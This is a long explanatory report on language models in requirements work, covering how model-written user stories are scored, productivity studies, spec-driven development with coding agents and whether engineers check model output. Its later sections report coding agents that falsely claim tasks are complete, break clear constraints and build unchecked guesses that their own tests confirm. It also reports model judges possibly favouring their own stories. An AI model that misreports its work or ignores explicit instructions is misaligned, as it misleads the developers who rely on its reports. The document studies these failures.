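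Most of the scoring methods also measure form or something close to it. The automatic checker looks for missing roles and extra conjunctions. The freelancers who compared stories from app reviews could see the original review, but none of their four scales measured whether the story was faithful to it. The five criteria in the camp experiment include a story's internal consistency but not its consistency with what the customer said.

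Judging content requires people who know the project, and there are few of them. Fincons had one such person, and fizor. had to keep its surveys short to limit its teams' work. An automated checker can score the form of thousands of stories with little effort, so there are many more scores for form than for content.

The small-model study scored the same documents on both form and content, and the gap between clarity and fidelity was a little under one point out of five. Subtracting one study's content score from another's form score would not give a valid measure of the gap, because the projects, models and scales are too different.

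### When a model is also the judge

Researchers who want to score thousands of stories often use a language model as the judge. This can hide the errors that matter most, because the judge may have the same gaps as the model that wrote the stories. If the writing model treats 30 minutes as a normal lifetime for a reset link, a similar model will probably accept that figure, even though neither has any information about what the shop decided.

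A model acting as judge may also favour its own writing. In the camp experiment, Claude 3 Opus rejected 17% of its own stories, a lower share than for any other model. The automatic checker, which tests for different things, found defects in 38% of them. Claude 3 Opus was one of the stronger models, so its stories could have been better, but the experiment can't rule out favouritism.

Quattrocchi and colleagues chose this judge because it agreed well with people on a sample of 153 stories. Its agreement with them was 0.87 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, while the human annotators' agreement with one another was between 0.74 and 0.78. But only 50 of those stories came from a model, GPT-3.5. The test therefore shows that Claude could apply the researchers' rules to stories it hadn't written. The researchers acknowledge the possible bias and argue that it doesn't affect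 their general findings.

Combining form and content in one score causes a different problem. *Agent4RE* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It uses a model to rate each specification from 1 to 4, with a single rating that balances how well it matches a human-written version against its general quality. A polished specification that leaves out the mailbox problem could get the same rating as a clumsy one that includes it, although the second would be much more useful to the shop.

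Model judges do better when they have specific things to look for. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents design specifications for real software, assesses each answer against about 30 criteria. On 852 of these checks, a single model judgment agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). On a much larger set of checks, nine separate model judgments were unanimous 86% of the time.

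This is good evidence that models can reliably apply a detailed list of criteria, but the list has to contain the right ones. A model judge will probably notice that the password story fails if the list includes "customers can get back in without access to their old mailbox". Without that criterion, all nine judgments could agree that the story passes when it should fail.

### Which errors should better models fix?

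Stronger models should make fewer errors that are visible in the text, such as stories that combine two needs, omit the benefit, duplicate another story or depart from the template. These errors were already becoming less common with older models. The defect rate fell from 56% to 2% between two versions of Claude Sonnet, and two examples in the prompt were enough to fix GPT-3.5's format. A model can also reread its whole draft and merge duplicates.

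Errors caused by limited memory should become rarer too. Newer models can take in much longer documents, so a team no longer has to shorten its meeting minutes to 3,000 words and risk losing a requirement. Pasquale and colleagues noted in 2025 that newer models had largely removed this limit. A long document can still contain contradictions, but the model will have both of the conflicting statements in its input.

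A stronger model should be better at comparing each requirement with the source and marking the ones that have no support, so the rate at which the small models of 2023 and 2024 invented requirements is probably a poor guide to current models. But much also depends on what the user asks for. A model asked to write a complete specification from three lines of notes has to guess, and a stronger model may simply make more plausible guesses.

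Some of the out-of-scope stories at fizor. would also be hard for any model to avoid. One respondent wanted the analyst and the customer to check the acceptance criteria against what they had agreed, including the price. If that agreement isn't in the design document, a feature can fit the product and still be outside the contract.

The variety of ideas may not improve much either. Quattrocchi and colleagues expect models to keep converging on the most likely requirements. In their experiment, the larger version of Llama 3.1 produced less varied stories than the smaller one. Their measure of variety depends heavily on wording, though, so this is more a reason to test newer models than a firm prediction.

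Missing requirements are the hardest to fix because the missing information may not be in anything the model can read. A strong model might well improve a draft by including a question about what happens to customers who have lost access to their email, since this is a common problem with password resets. But without being told that most of this shop's locked-out customers have this problem, the model might treat it as a rare exception.

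Whether information is missing also depends on what the team gives the model. The support desk's records may show that the callers' companies have merged or changed their names, and a model with access to those records could find the pattern faster than a person. If the desk only writes "forgot password" for each call, somebody has to ask the customers.

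## Do people write requirements faster or better with a language model?

People write requirements faster with a language model, and the text often scores a little better on form. In the most direct experiment, professionals needed between a quarter and a third less time, though the saving looks much smaller when spread over a working week. There is weaker evidence that the requirements also match users' needs more closely.

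### The experiment with 41 professionals

Most of the drafts in the previous section came straight from a model, but Bluemelhuber and Junker (2026), in *Engineering Better Requirements*, tested professionals working with and without one. They invited 127 employees of a global manufacturer whose jobs include requirements work, and 41 gave complete and valid answers. Each person did six short tasks online, three with ChatGPT open in another browser window and three without. The order of the two halves was random, and participants could write whatever prompts they liked. The researchers don't name the version of ChatGPT, but it was probably a model from 2024 or early 2025.

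In the simple tasks, participants listed requirements for everyday objects such as forks and hammers. In the medium tasks, they corrected flawed requirements for the software that controls a device's sound and light signals. In the complex tasks, they read a description of one of the company's products and wrote the hardware and software requirements it implied.

| Tasks | Mean time without ChatGPT | Mean time with ChatGPT | Time saved | Quality without (1–7) | Quality with (1–7) |
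|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 265 seconds | 185 seconds | 30% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Medium | 358 seconds | 247 seconds | 31% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Complex | 429 seconds | 318 seconds | 26% | 3.2 | 3.6 |

All three time savings were statistically significant, but the gain in quality was significant only on the simple tasks. The gain on the complex tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The test statistics imply that all 41 people were faster with ChatGPT on the medium tasks, and all but one were faster with it on the complex tasks. Luck can't explain that, but a difference between the tasks might. The paper doesn't make clear whether the tasks switched between the two halves. If everyone described the fork without ChatGPT and the hammer with it, they could have saved some of the time because a hammer is quicker to describe.

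However, nearly half of these users rated their skill with such tools as basic, and about a fifth had none. People with more practice and a model from late 2026 might well save more time.

For the medium tasks, mean quality was the same with and without ChatGPT, but a one-sided test for improvement gave a p-value of 0.99. A value so close to 1 means that scores tended to be lower with ChatGPT, and a test for a decline would have been significant. Perhaps a few people did much better with ChatGPT while a larger number did slightly worse. The results may also contain a mistake, because the reported effect size is too small for the test statistic. Either way, summarizing the result as "no difference" is more favorable to ChatGPT than the evidence supports.

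### What the quality scores measure

Two experts, each with more than ten years' experience, scored every answer, and they agreed fairly well. They looked for consistency, active voice, one requirement per sentence, no negations, and testability. These criteria are mostly about form, and none covers whether a requirement is correct or whether an important one is missing. That is a problem for the complex tasks, where the aim was to find requirements that the description only implied. Someone who found four of them and wrote them neatly could score higher than someone who found nine but wrote them less neatly.

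Some of these rules also matter less than others to the people who use the requirements. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (2024), Frattini, Fucci and colleagues had 25 people from industry and universities turn four requirements with different defects into domain models, which are diagrams of the things a requirement mentions and how they relate. Passive voice had only a minor effect on the diagrams, whereas ambiguous pronouns led people to draw incorrect links. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) combines three studies of passive voice and also reports a slight negative effect.

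In the password feature, the passive "a reset link shall be sent" is poor style, but a developer will probably know what to build. "When the customer opens the email with the link, it expires" is worse, because "it" could mean the email or the link. A rater who checks for active voice would penalise the first sentence and could pass the second.

The tasks were also short, about three to seven minutes on average. Nobody had to interview a customer or settle a disagreement between colleagues, and nobody built anything from the results. The experiment therefore can't show whether the time saved in writing was later spent answering developers' questions.

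The only clear gain in quality came from the forks and hammers, whose requirements almost everyone knows, including the model.

### Revising what stakeholders wrote

The people who have a need are the best judges of whether a requirement expresses it accurately. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 software engineering students and professionals in Germany to make this judgment. Each participant wrote five user stories for a new development environment, the kind of program in which developers write and test code. All of them already used such programs.

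A moderator then gave the stories to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, along with each participant's age, gender, education and experience. The prompt was to act as a product owner and make the stories clearer and more complete. Participants rated each revision against their own version on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better".

The typical rating was "better" for all four qualities: alignment with what the person meant, readability, clarity of the reason, and lack of ambiguity. Alignment improved least and received the most "worse" ratings. In 43% of cases, participants said the revision added something they hadn't mentioned but considered important, and in 35% they said it helped them understand their own requirement.

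The revisions mostly kept the original meaning. Twenty of the 26 participants reported no lost detail in any of their five stories, and participants found factual or logical errors in 7 of the 130 revisions. However, one person said a revision had missed the core of the requirement, and nine comments about weaknesses mentioned lost meaning or a shift in focus.

The low error rate may be an underestimate. The ten more experienced participants found six of the seven errors. They found errors in 12% of their revisions, compared with about 1% for everyone else. It seems more likely that they noticed more errors than that their requirements were harder to rewrite.

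The participants also knew that an AI had written the revisions. Mircea and colleagues didn't compare the revisions with a second attempt by the same person, and most people can improve a sentence by rereading it ten minutes later. The added details are hard to interpret too, because people may agree to a sensible suggestion that they would never have made. A customer might well agree that the reset link should expire after 30 minutes, but would also have agreed to 10 minutes or two hours.

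One big advantage of the set-up over a product owner drafting alone is that the person with the need reads the result straight away. A locked-out customer who sees "so that I can get back in using my email" can point out that the mailbox no longer exists. The researchers didn't measure time, so it isn't clear whether the set-up is quicker than an ordinary conversation.

### Other comparisons

Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, also had people judge requirements written from their own ideas. Fifty people each described software they wanted. GPT-4, a 2023 model, turned each description into requirements from a single prompt, and a freelance expert did the same in one hour. The model's documents scored 1.12 points higher on a 10-point scale for alignment with the original idea, and the two did not differ significantly in completeness.

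This is a better result for content than most, but the experts were at an unusual disadvantage because they couldn't ask the person any questions, which ruled out much of what a good analyst does. The model's document was also always "Document 01", so it may have benefited from coming first.

Hymel and Johnson, who work at the software company Crowdbotics, report that the model was 720 times as fast as the experts. But they had fixed the experts' time at an hour, so the figure only means the model took about five seconds. It doesn't include the time someone needs to read the model's output.

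Inthongsuk and colleagues, whose checking tool appeared in the first section, ran the test with the newest models. Ten practitioners in Thailand ranked three versions of ten requirements from public documents without knowing which was which. The rewrite by GPT-5.4 came first in 74 of the 100 rankings, the one by Gemini 3.5 Flash in 25, and the original in one. This is strong evidence that the models improved the form of the requirements, but the practitioners had no connection with the projects, so they couldn't have known whether a rewrite still matched what the customer wanted.

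They then tried the tool on their own requirements and rated it 4.2 out of 5 both for keeping the meaning and for reducing their review time, but nobody timed them. Other reports of saved time also rely on people's impressions. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), 81% of the product managers who don't manage other people agreed that generative AI often saves them time, and engineers at the software company XITASO also report savings.

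Apart from an experiment with students who wrote user stories, most of the controlled evidence is about related kinds of work. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested a tool from their own employer, Figma, that generates designs from prompts. They had 50 designers and 50 product managers make three changes to the design of a social media app. Among those who completed the tasks, people with the tool took about 20% less time. Product managers saved more time than designers, whose overall saving was not statistically significant on its own. Every participant had a picture of the finished design, so nobody had to work out what to build.

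In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), people using generative AI were 34% faster on a document task and scored 17% higher for quality. On a data task, they scored 12% lower for quality and were not significantly faster. The document task is closer to writing requirements, and its time saving is similar to what Bluemelhuber and Junker found.

Part of these time savings may come from how little people edit. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2023 writing experiment by Noy and Zhang in which most people with ChatGPT submitted its text unchanged or with slight edits, after an average of three minutes' editing. Light editing is fine for a routine letter, but with requirements, some of the time saved may be checking that somebody else has to do later. Bluemelhuber and Junker didn't log the prompts, so we can't tell how much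 this happened in their experiment.

### What a faster draft means for the working week

Saving 30% of the time spent on one task saves a smaller share of the time spent on the whole job. In a hypothetical example, someone works 40 hours a week and spends four of them (10%) on specification. If a model cuts that time by 30%, it saves 72 minutes, or 3% of the week, not counting any time spent on extra checking.

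| Share of the week spent on specification | Time saved per week | Share of the week saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22 minutes | 0.9% |
| 5.5% | 40 minutes | 1.7% |
| 10% | 72 minutes | 3% |
| 30% | 3 hours 36 minutes | 9% |

For developers, the first two rows are more realistic than the third. Developers sampled in *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) spent about 5.5% of their time on specification, compared with 3% in an earlier study by Meyer and colleagues. Developers spend more time on other activities. The 484 Microsoft developers surveyed in mid-2024 for *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) spent about 12% of their time on communication and meetings and 11% on coding. The last row might suit a product owner or requirements engineer, but its 30% share is a guess.

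All four rows probably overstate the benefit, because the experiment timed only work at a keyboard. Specification also includes talking to customers and waiting for answers, which faster drafting doesn't shorten.

Checking uses up more of this time. If the person with 72 minutes to spare writes ten stories a week and spends an extra five minutes on each checking where the details came from, that takes 50 of the 72 minutes.

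A language model may not make checking requirements any faster. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 students looked for defects in the requirements for two simple video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. They took about as long with ChatGPT as without it, and their scores for finding defects were about 8% lower with it. The students were beginners using models from 2024 and 2025, so experienced engineers with current models could do better.

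If the dead-mailbox error gets through and takes two working days, or 16 hours, to fix after release, it cancels almost 44 weeks of savings for someone who checks and saves 22 minutes a week. For someone who skips the checks and saves the full 72 minutes, it cancels a little over 13 weeks of savings. The five-minute checks save as much time as they take if they catch one such error about every 19 weeks.

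Errors that are quick to fix matter much less. In the commercial projects that Menzies and colleagues analysed, a typical requirements defect took about half an hour or less to fix before delivery, so fixing one takes less time than is saved in the week.

This calculation should count only errors that the person would have avoided when writing alone. A product owner without a model could easily have missed the dead mailboxes too. If the model's draft includes a question about customers who have lost access to their email, and somebody follows it up, the model has saved two days instead of 72 minutes. The effect on time-consuming errors could therefore matter far more than the 30%, but none of these experiments measured it.

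Studies of whole jobs also find small effects. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, and about half of them saved essentially no time. People who saved more time didn't report producing more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers spent most of the saved time on leisure at work.

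Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked survey answers to payroll records for Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers. They found no effect of chatbots on recorded hours by the end of 2024, and their estimates rule out an average change of more than 2%. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. A product owner would probably also spend the 72 minutes on other tasks. If those include calling customers about their old mailboxes, the requirements could improve even though the working week is no shorter.

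## What happens when coding agents build from model-written specifications?

In the largest study of this way of working, most practitioners find that coding agents become more reliable when they build from a written specification. The models improved a lot over the same period, though, and the few measurements so far don't show how much the specifications contribute. If nobody found out a fact that the specification needs, the model writing it may guess, and the agent may then build that guess exactly as written, along with a test that confirms it.

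### From a wish to working code

In spec-driven development, a coding agent builds software from a written specification. Proponents contrast this with "vibe coding", in which a developer describes what they want in a chat, tries out the result and asks for changes. Vibe coding is quick, but the reasons for the product's behaviour stay in a chat that colleagues and later agents rarely see.

Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, divides the work into specifying, planning, implementing and validating. For the password feature, it could go like this:

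1. **Intent:** The product owner tells the agent that customers should be able to reset their passwords by email, and that the link shouldn't stay live forever.
2. **Specification:** The agent asks a few questions and drafts the user story and its acceptance criteria, including the 30-minute limit. The product owner corrects the draft.
3. **Plan:** The agent works out how to build the feature. It needs somewhere to store the links, a way to send mail and a new page for choosing a password.
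4. **Task list:** The agent divides the plan into small jobs, such as "reject expired links".
5. **Code:** The agent does the jobs one after another.
6. **Tests:** The agent turns each acceptance criterion into a test. One test opens a link after 31 minutes and expects the system to refuse it.

In Piskala's version, people review the result of each phase before the next one starts. If the code and the specification differ, the team decides which is wrong and corrects it.

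Teams also differ in what they do with the specification afterwards. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three levels. A spec-first team writes the specification for the task at hand and may then forget about it. A spec-anchored team keeps it and uses it for later changes to the feature. With spec-as-source, people edit only the specification, never the code. Every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first, but many were vague about how to keep the specification up to date.

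### How Spec Kit, Kiro and OpenSpec differ

The three most widely used tools follow roughly the same steps. As Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe them in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Spec Kit goes from specification to plan, tasks and code. Kiro keeps requirements, design and tasks in separate files, and OpenSpec adds a proposal and an archive of finished changes.

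The tools differ more in approval and upkeep. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools' documentation and measured the specifications that people published with them.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | GitHub | Amazon | Fission AI |
| One specification covers | One change | One feature | One part of the system, with a separate document for each change |
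| Technical design belongs in | A plan file | A design file | A design file |
| Approval | The user starts each step | The user approves each phase | None required |
| Upkeep | The team decides | One current document per feature | A current document plus an archive of past changes |
| Checking code against the specification | On request | Optional tests based on the requirements | On request |
| Typical length | 1,286 words | 877 words | 527 words for a part of the system, about 300 for a change |

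Suppose the shop later lets customers reset their passwords by text message. A Kiro user would update the existing requirements for password resets. With Spec Kit, the agent would start a new set of documents, and the team would have to decide whether to update the old set too. In OpenSpec, the agent would describe the change in a separate document. The tool would then merge the change into the main specification and archive the document.

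### The proponents' case

Piskala writes that "AI models are excellent at pattern completion but poor at mind reading". In Piskala's example, a developer asks an agent to add photo sharing to an app. The agent has to guess the file formats, the size limit and who may delete a photo, and many of its guesses will be wrong. If the developer specifies JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB that only the uploader can delete, the agent has far less to guess.

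Companies make a similar argument about teams. In Microsoft's *Engineering the frontier firm*, a manager in the company's IT group explains that faster individual developers hadn't made the team faster. The group blamed a process built around handovers between people, each of which "introduces a gap in intent". A specification shared by everyone, including the agent, is supposed to close those gaps. Microsoft (2026) recommends Spec Kit to developers on the same grounds of shared intent and early validation. GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* goes further by treating the specification as the product and the code as its output, so engineers must review and maintain the specification as strictly as code.

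Microsoft owns GitHub, so it has an interest in Spec Kit's success. GEICO, an insurer, doesn't sell these tools, so its support is more independent, but it is also describing a method it has already chosen.

Piskala also cites early studies in which specifications reduced errors in generated code by up to 50%. That figure is a best case, and it applies to specifications that people had refined. The 10 MB limit in the photo example likewise helps because a person chose it. If a model had chosen it, the agent would have a more precise instruction but no more information about what the developer wanted.

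### How people work with these specifications

Agarwal and colleagues studied how far practice differs from what the toolmakers recommend. They analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments and interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026. Eight of the 21 had built and released a tool for spec-driven development. The researchers treated these eight accounts as the recommended way of working and compared the other 13 accounts with them.

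They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, and searched separately for Kiro's files. Nearly all the files date from 2025 or later, and 92% from 2026. The collection includes homework and abandoned experiments, and one app generator produced 13,749 of the repositories. They therefore focused on 266 repositories that used a known tool, had at least ten stars from other users and had at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) affecting specifications.

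Nearly all the people interviewed used agents to draft their specifications. They usually supplied the intent and reviewed the result, and wrote the text themselves mainly when the work was especially uncertain. Most skipped the method for small changes, bug fixes and throwaway scripts. In the repositories, an estimated 82% of specifications described new features.

The toolmakers mostly wanted specifications to describe what the software should do, not how to build it. But an estimated 77.6% of the specifications contained implementation detail, based on a model's classification of 1,000 of them. Three quarters of those named specific pieces of code, file paths, data structures or software versions. People had good reason to add such detail, because an agent can't guess how a company's internal systems work. Some also didn't trust the agent to handle a complex task without it. However, a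 specification that names a piece of code becomes wrong as soon as a developer reorganises that code, even if customers notice no difference.

People often didn't read the specifications closely. Of the 13 tool users, three read them in full, six read them partly or skimmed them, and four left the review mainly to other agents. Four of the eight toolmakers read everything. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several colleagues reviewed specifications together, so close reading may depend on the workplace as much as on the person.

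The repositories contain few signs of people working on specifications together:

- 98.3% of the specification files had a single author.
- Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to lines in specifications, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments at all.
- 81.5% of the files had only one recorded commit, which suggests that nobody revised them later.

Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures. If two people discuss a specification on a call, GitHub still lists only the person who committed it. The commit counts also understate revision. They miss edits made before a file moved to another folder, and OpenSpec moves the document for every finished change into its archive. Developers also sometimes combine several edits into one commit.

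The archive also raises the 81.5% figure. Archived changes make up about half the files, and 95% of them have one commit. They record finished work, so there's little reason to revise them. Without them, the share of files with one commit falls to about two thirds. People may never have updated many of the remaining specifications, but a single commit doesn't show that a document is out of date, because the behaviour it describes may not have changed either.

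The interviews are better evidence that people don't read specifications closely, although a sample of 21 volunteers can't show how common this is. Public repositories may also differ a lot from companies with product owners and requirements engineers.

### When the specification and the code disagree

Suppose the shop has approved the 30-minute limit, but the agent builds a reset link that lasts 60 minutes. This is implementation drift, in which the agent departs from the specification while building. Now suppose the agent builds the link correctly. A few months later, customers complain that their mail arrives too late, so a developer changes the limit to 60 minutes and forgets to update the document. This is spec decay, in which the specification goes out of date because the code changed. In both cases the limit is 30 minutes in the document and 60 in the code, but the code is wrong in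 the first case and the document is wrong in the second.

Agarwal and colleagues use almost the same example, with a login session instead of a link. Eight of their 21 participants said agents departed from specifications, and seven said specifications went out of date. One participant complained that an agent "just goes off the rails" and does things nobody asked for.

An automatic check can find the mismatch, but it can't determine which number the shop wants. An agent that treats the specification as the authority might "correct" the code back to 30 minutes, and the complaints would start again. To prevent this, somebody has to remember the reason for the change or have written it down, which is less likely when the repair was urgent. One participant said there's no time for the whole process when a live system needs fixing, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such gaps add to "intent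 debt", the gradual loss of the reasons behind a system.

Decay also spreads beyond the feature a developer is working on. If the shop allows 60 minutes for reset links, it may need to change the help page, the security rules and the specification for new accounts. A developer who updates only the password document leaves the others wrong. OpenSpec's check covers one change at a time, so participants who wanted to catch later decay had to build their own. These checks cost extra and didn't always work; one participant's command worked about half the time.

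Having a specification to compare with doesn't necessarily help people find drift, either. In a small experiment from InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, five experienced reviewers looked for errors in two AI-generated banking services. They found slightly more than half of the errors, whether or not they had the approved specification. With it, they took 48 minutes on average instead of 27, but they could link 81% of their findings to a particular rule, which they couldn't do without it. That should make it easier to settle whether a reported problem is an error.

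A careful reader can at least notice a contradiction. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) describes whenwords, a small open-source project that consists only of a specification and tests, from which an agent generates the code. The specification required rounding up in several situations, but three of the tests required rounding down. An outside reader noticed the conflict and reported it.

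### When the specification, code and tests are all wrong

If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three may contain the same mistake. The guessed 30-minute limit, for example, can end up in the product with a passing test, and the agent can truthfully report that the feature meets its acceptance criteria. But if mail to some business customers takes 40 minutes to arrive, those customers still can't get in.

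On a human team, a developer and a tester might each read "shouldn't stay live forever" and choose different limits. The test would then fail, and somebody would have to ask the product owner. Two people can share an assumption, but separate readings give a team more chances to discover that nobody has decided the limit.

Agarwal and colleagues warn about this kind of error but didn't count how often it happens. Their interviews suggest that the conditions for it are common. Agents drafted most of the specifications, nearly all participants relied on agent-written tests, and only some also reviewed the code by hand. The researchers add that handing the review of a specification to an agent removes the one point at which a person decides what the system should do.

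WiLine's *Spec driven development solution to vibe coding* describes an agent that derived a five-minute budget, as a measure of success, from a principle in Spec Kit's "constitution", a file whose principles GitHub describes as immutable. Nobody had decided that the five-minute figure was fixed, but it stayed in place until a person challenged it.

Some participants in the interviews insisted that an agent shouldn't review its own work. A second agent may well catch coding mistakes, or notice that the reset link works twice. But if it has only the specification, it can't tell that the 30 minutes was a guess. It would also need the original notes, so it could search them for the number and report that it isn't there.

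Even this wouldn't reveal the dead mailboxes, because the notes don't mention them. Claudino and colleagues list 40 good practices for specifications, and approval steps give people a chance to apply them, but somebody still has to know what to look for.

### Benefits and costs

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 people, 18 of whom reported that specifications made agents more reliable. Tool users described better code, less rework and longer tasks that needed less supervision. But they had adopted the method while the models were improving, and they couldn't separate the two effects. One concluded that the improvement "has largely to do with models becoming so much better".

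One team reported on Reddit that spec-driven work typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team said it couldn't prove that the method had improved the code. These figures come from one post about one team's projects, so they may not apply elsewhere. However, 14 of the 21 people interviewed raised concerns about cost. Those who considered the cost worthwhile expected to spend more on planning and less on repairs.

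OrangeLoops' *Spec-Driven Development with AI* (2026) describes an experiment with Spec Kit and reports that the workflow works best when the scope, design requirements and acceptance criteria are explicit before the agent generates any code. Somebody has to spend time making those decisions first.

Some of the benefit of a specification may come from thinking before building, whether or not the agent uses the document. Several people told Agarwal and colleagues that reading an agent's draft made them realise what they hadn't decided yet. To test this, the researchers suggest comparing developers who write a specification and give it to the agent, developers who write one but withhold it, and developers who write none. If the first two groups did equally well, writing the specification would matter more than giving it to the agent.

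InfoQ reports a similar comparison in which models did the reasoning. On simple programming tasks, they scored 59% when they wrote code straight away, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about unusual cases first but wrote no specification. The specification seems to have helped mainly by making the model reason before coding, which current models often do anyway.

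On a harder task, a banking service with 20 rules, a weak model seemed to do better when it wrote a specification first and then built from it in a fresh step. It passed 45% of the checks that way, compared with 23.8% both when it wrote the specification and code in one go and when it wrote only code. There were only four runs, so the difference could be chance, and the two-step method also gave the model a second attempt at the problem. A strong model gained only about two percentage points from working to a specification, compared with about 21 for the weak one. It had little room to improve, so this doesn't rule out larger gains on projects that are hard for current models too.

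Studies of real projects are larger but harder to interpret. Hill's working paper *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026) covers 88,052 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 119 open-source projects. Hill identified spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the description. These signs show that somebody wrote down what the change was for, but not that a model wrote the text or that an agent built from it. Agarwal and colleagues describe Hill's method but don't give the results, which they don't consider directly comparable with their own.

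Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects for quality. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the best-scoring third and 20.4% in the worst. This difference fits the proponents' case, but team size could also explain it. The best third had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three in the worst, and larger teams may both write better specifications and test their code more thoroughly. Results for the number of bugs relative to the amount of code were mixed, and the researchers treat the link between specification quality and bugs as an idea for further study.

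### Do agents do better with instructions that a model wrote?

The most careful experiment on this question tested context files, which are related to specifications but don't describe the feature the agent should build. A context file, often called AGENTS.md, explains how a project works, for example how its folders are organised and which tools to use.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 300 tasks from popular open-source projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. The agents ran on models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did each task with no context file and with one that a model had written. For the lesser-known projects, they also did each task with the context file that the project's developers had committed. The text of the developers' files suggested that people had written or edited them.

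| Context file | Change in tasks solved, compared with no file | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, popular projects | –0.5% | +20% |
| Model-written, lesser-known projects | –2% | +23% |
| Developers' own, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the three changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The gap is about 4.4 points based on the averages in the table, but 7% in the paper's introduction. Either way, the advantage is modest, and it appeared in a single comparison on 138 tasks.

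A likely reason is that the model-written files contained little the agent couldn't find itself. Most had an overview of the project, but it didn't help agents find the relevant files faster. A developer can add things that aren't in the code, such as an unusual convention. A stronger model didn't reliably write better files, which makes sense if the useful information isn't in the project. The same may hold for specifications. If an agent can read the meeting notes, a model's summary of them adds nothing, but the product owner's answer about the link's lifetime adds information the notes lack.

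The agents followed the files well. They used a tool 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. The poor results therefore didn't come from agents ignoring the files. The agents would presumably follow mistaken instructions too.

The experiment can't show that model-written specifications are useless. For the 138 tasks from lesser-known projects, the agents got a clear description of the expected behaviour, which a model had prepared using the original developers' solution. This description was in effect a good specification, and the context file was an extra. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also mentions another study in which context files made agents more efficient, so the files may not always add cost.

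### What goes wrong in real sessions

Agents may follow a developer's instructions less closely over a long conversation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 recorded sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, using GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. People checked a sample of these episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

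In 38% of the 16,118 episodes, an agent broke an explicit constraint. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it falsely reported its own work. An episode could fall into more than one group. In one case, a developer asked for a small database change and the agent made a much larger one. In another, the developer wanted numbered pages and got infinite scrolling.

A specification should help more with misreadings than with broken constraints. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer's request had left out something important, which a good specification might have included. But in 74% of the broken constraints, the agent had received a clear instruction and failed to follow it. Across all the episodes, failure to follow instructions was a more common cause (36%) than unclear instructions (15%). A written specification directly addresses unclear instructions, but when an agent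 doesn't follow clear ones, it mainly gives the team something to test against.

These shares are approximate. GPT-5.4 matched human experts' judgement of the cause only 72% of the time, and it couldn't determine a cause in 27% of episodes. The developers also weren't chosen for using specifications, so agents given a well-organised specification might break fewer constraints.

False reports are a particular risk in spec-driven development, where a team may rely on the agent to report which tasks are complete. In more than a quarter of the false reports, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, for example by claiming to have met a condition when it hadn't. Most conversations don't show how the problem ended, and only 1,504 episodes (9%) had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the problem was resolved only after the developer objected.

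Developers objected less often per message over time, so agents seem to have improved, although the kinds of session changed too. Broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the objections. Models from late 2026 may well do better on both. But the study includes only problems that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. If the agent builds the 30-minute link exactly as the specification describes and the test passes, the developer has nothing to object to, and the session counts as a success.

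## Do engineers check what the model wrote, and what makes checking work?

Most engineers say they check a model's work, but checking often fails. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues hid errors in a coding agent's output, and people left 61% of them unfixed, usually while confident in the result. No published experiment seems to have done the same with model-written specifications, which are probably harder to check than code because nobody can run them. Several remedies look sensible, but most of the evidence for them is that people found them useful.

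### Telling over-reliance from dependence

Using a model every day shows dependence, but it doesn't show how well someone checks the drafts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance as something people do, such as accepting a wrong answer or handing over a decision they should have kept. Trust is an attitude that may or may not lead to over-reliance. They add that over-reliance and long-term dependence can each occur without the other. For example, someone who uses a model only once a year can still over-rely on it.

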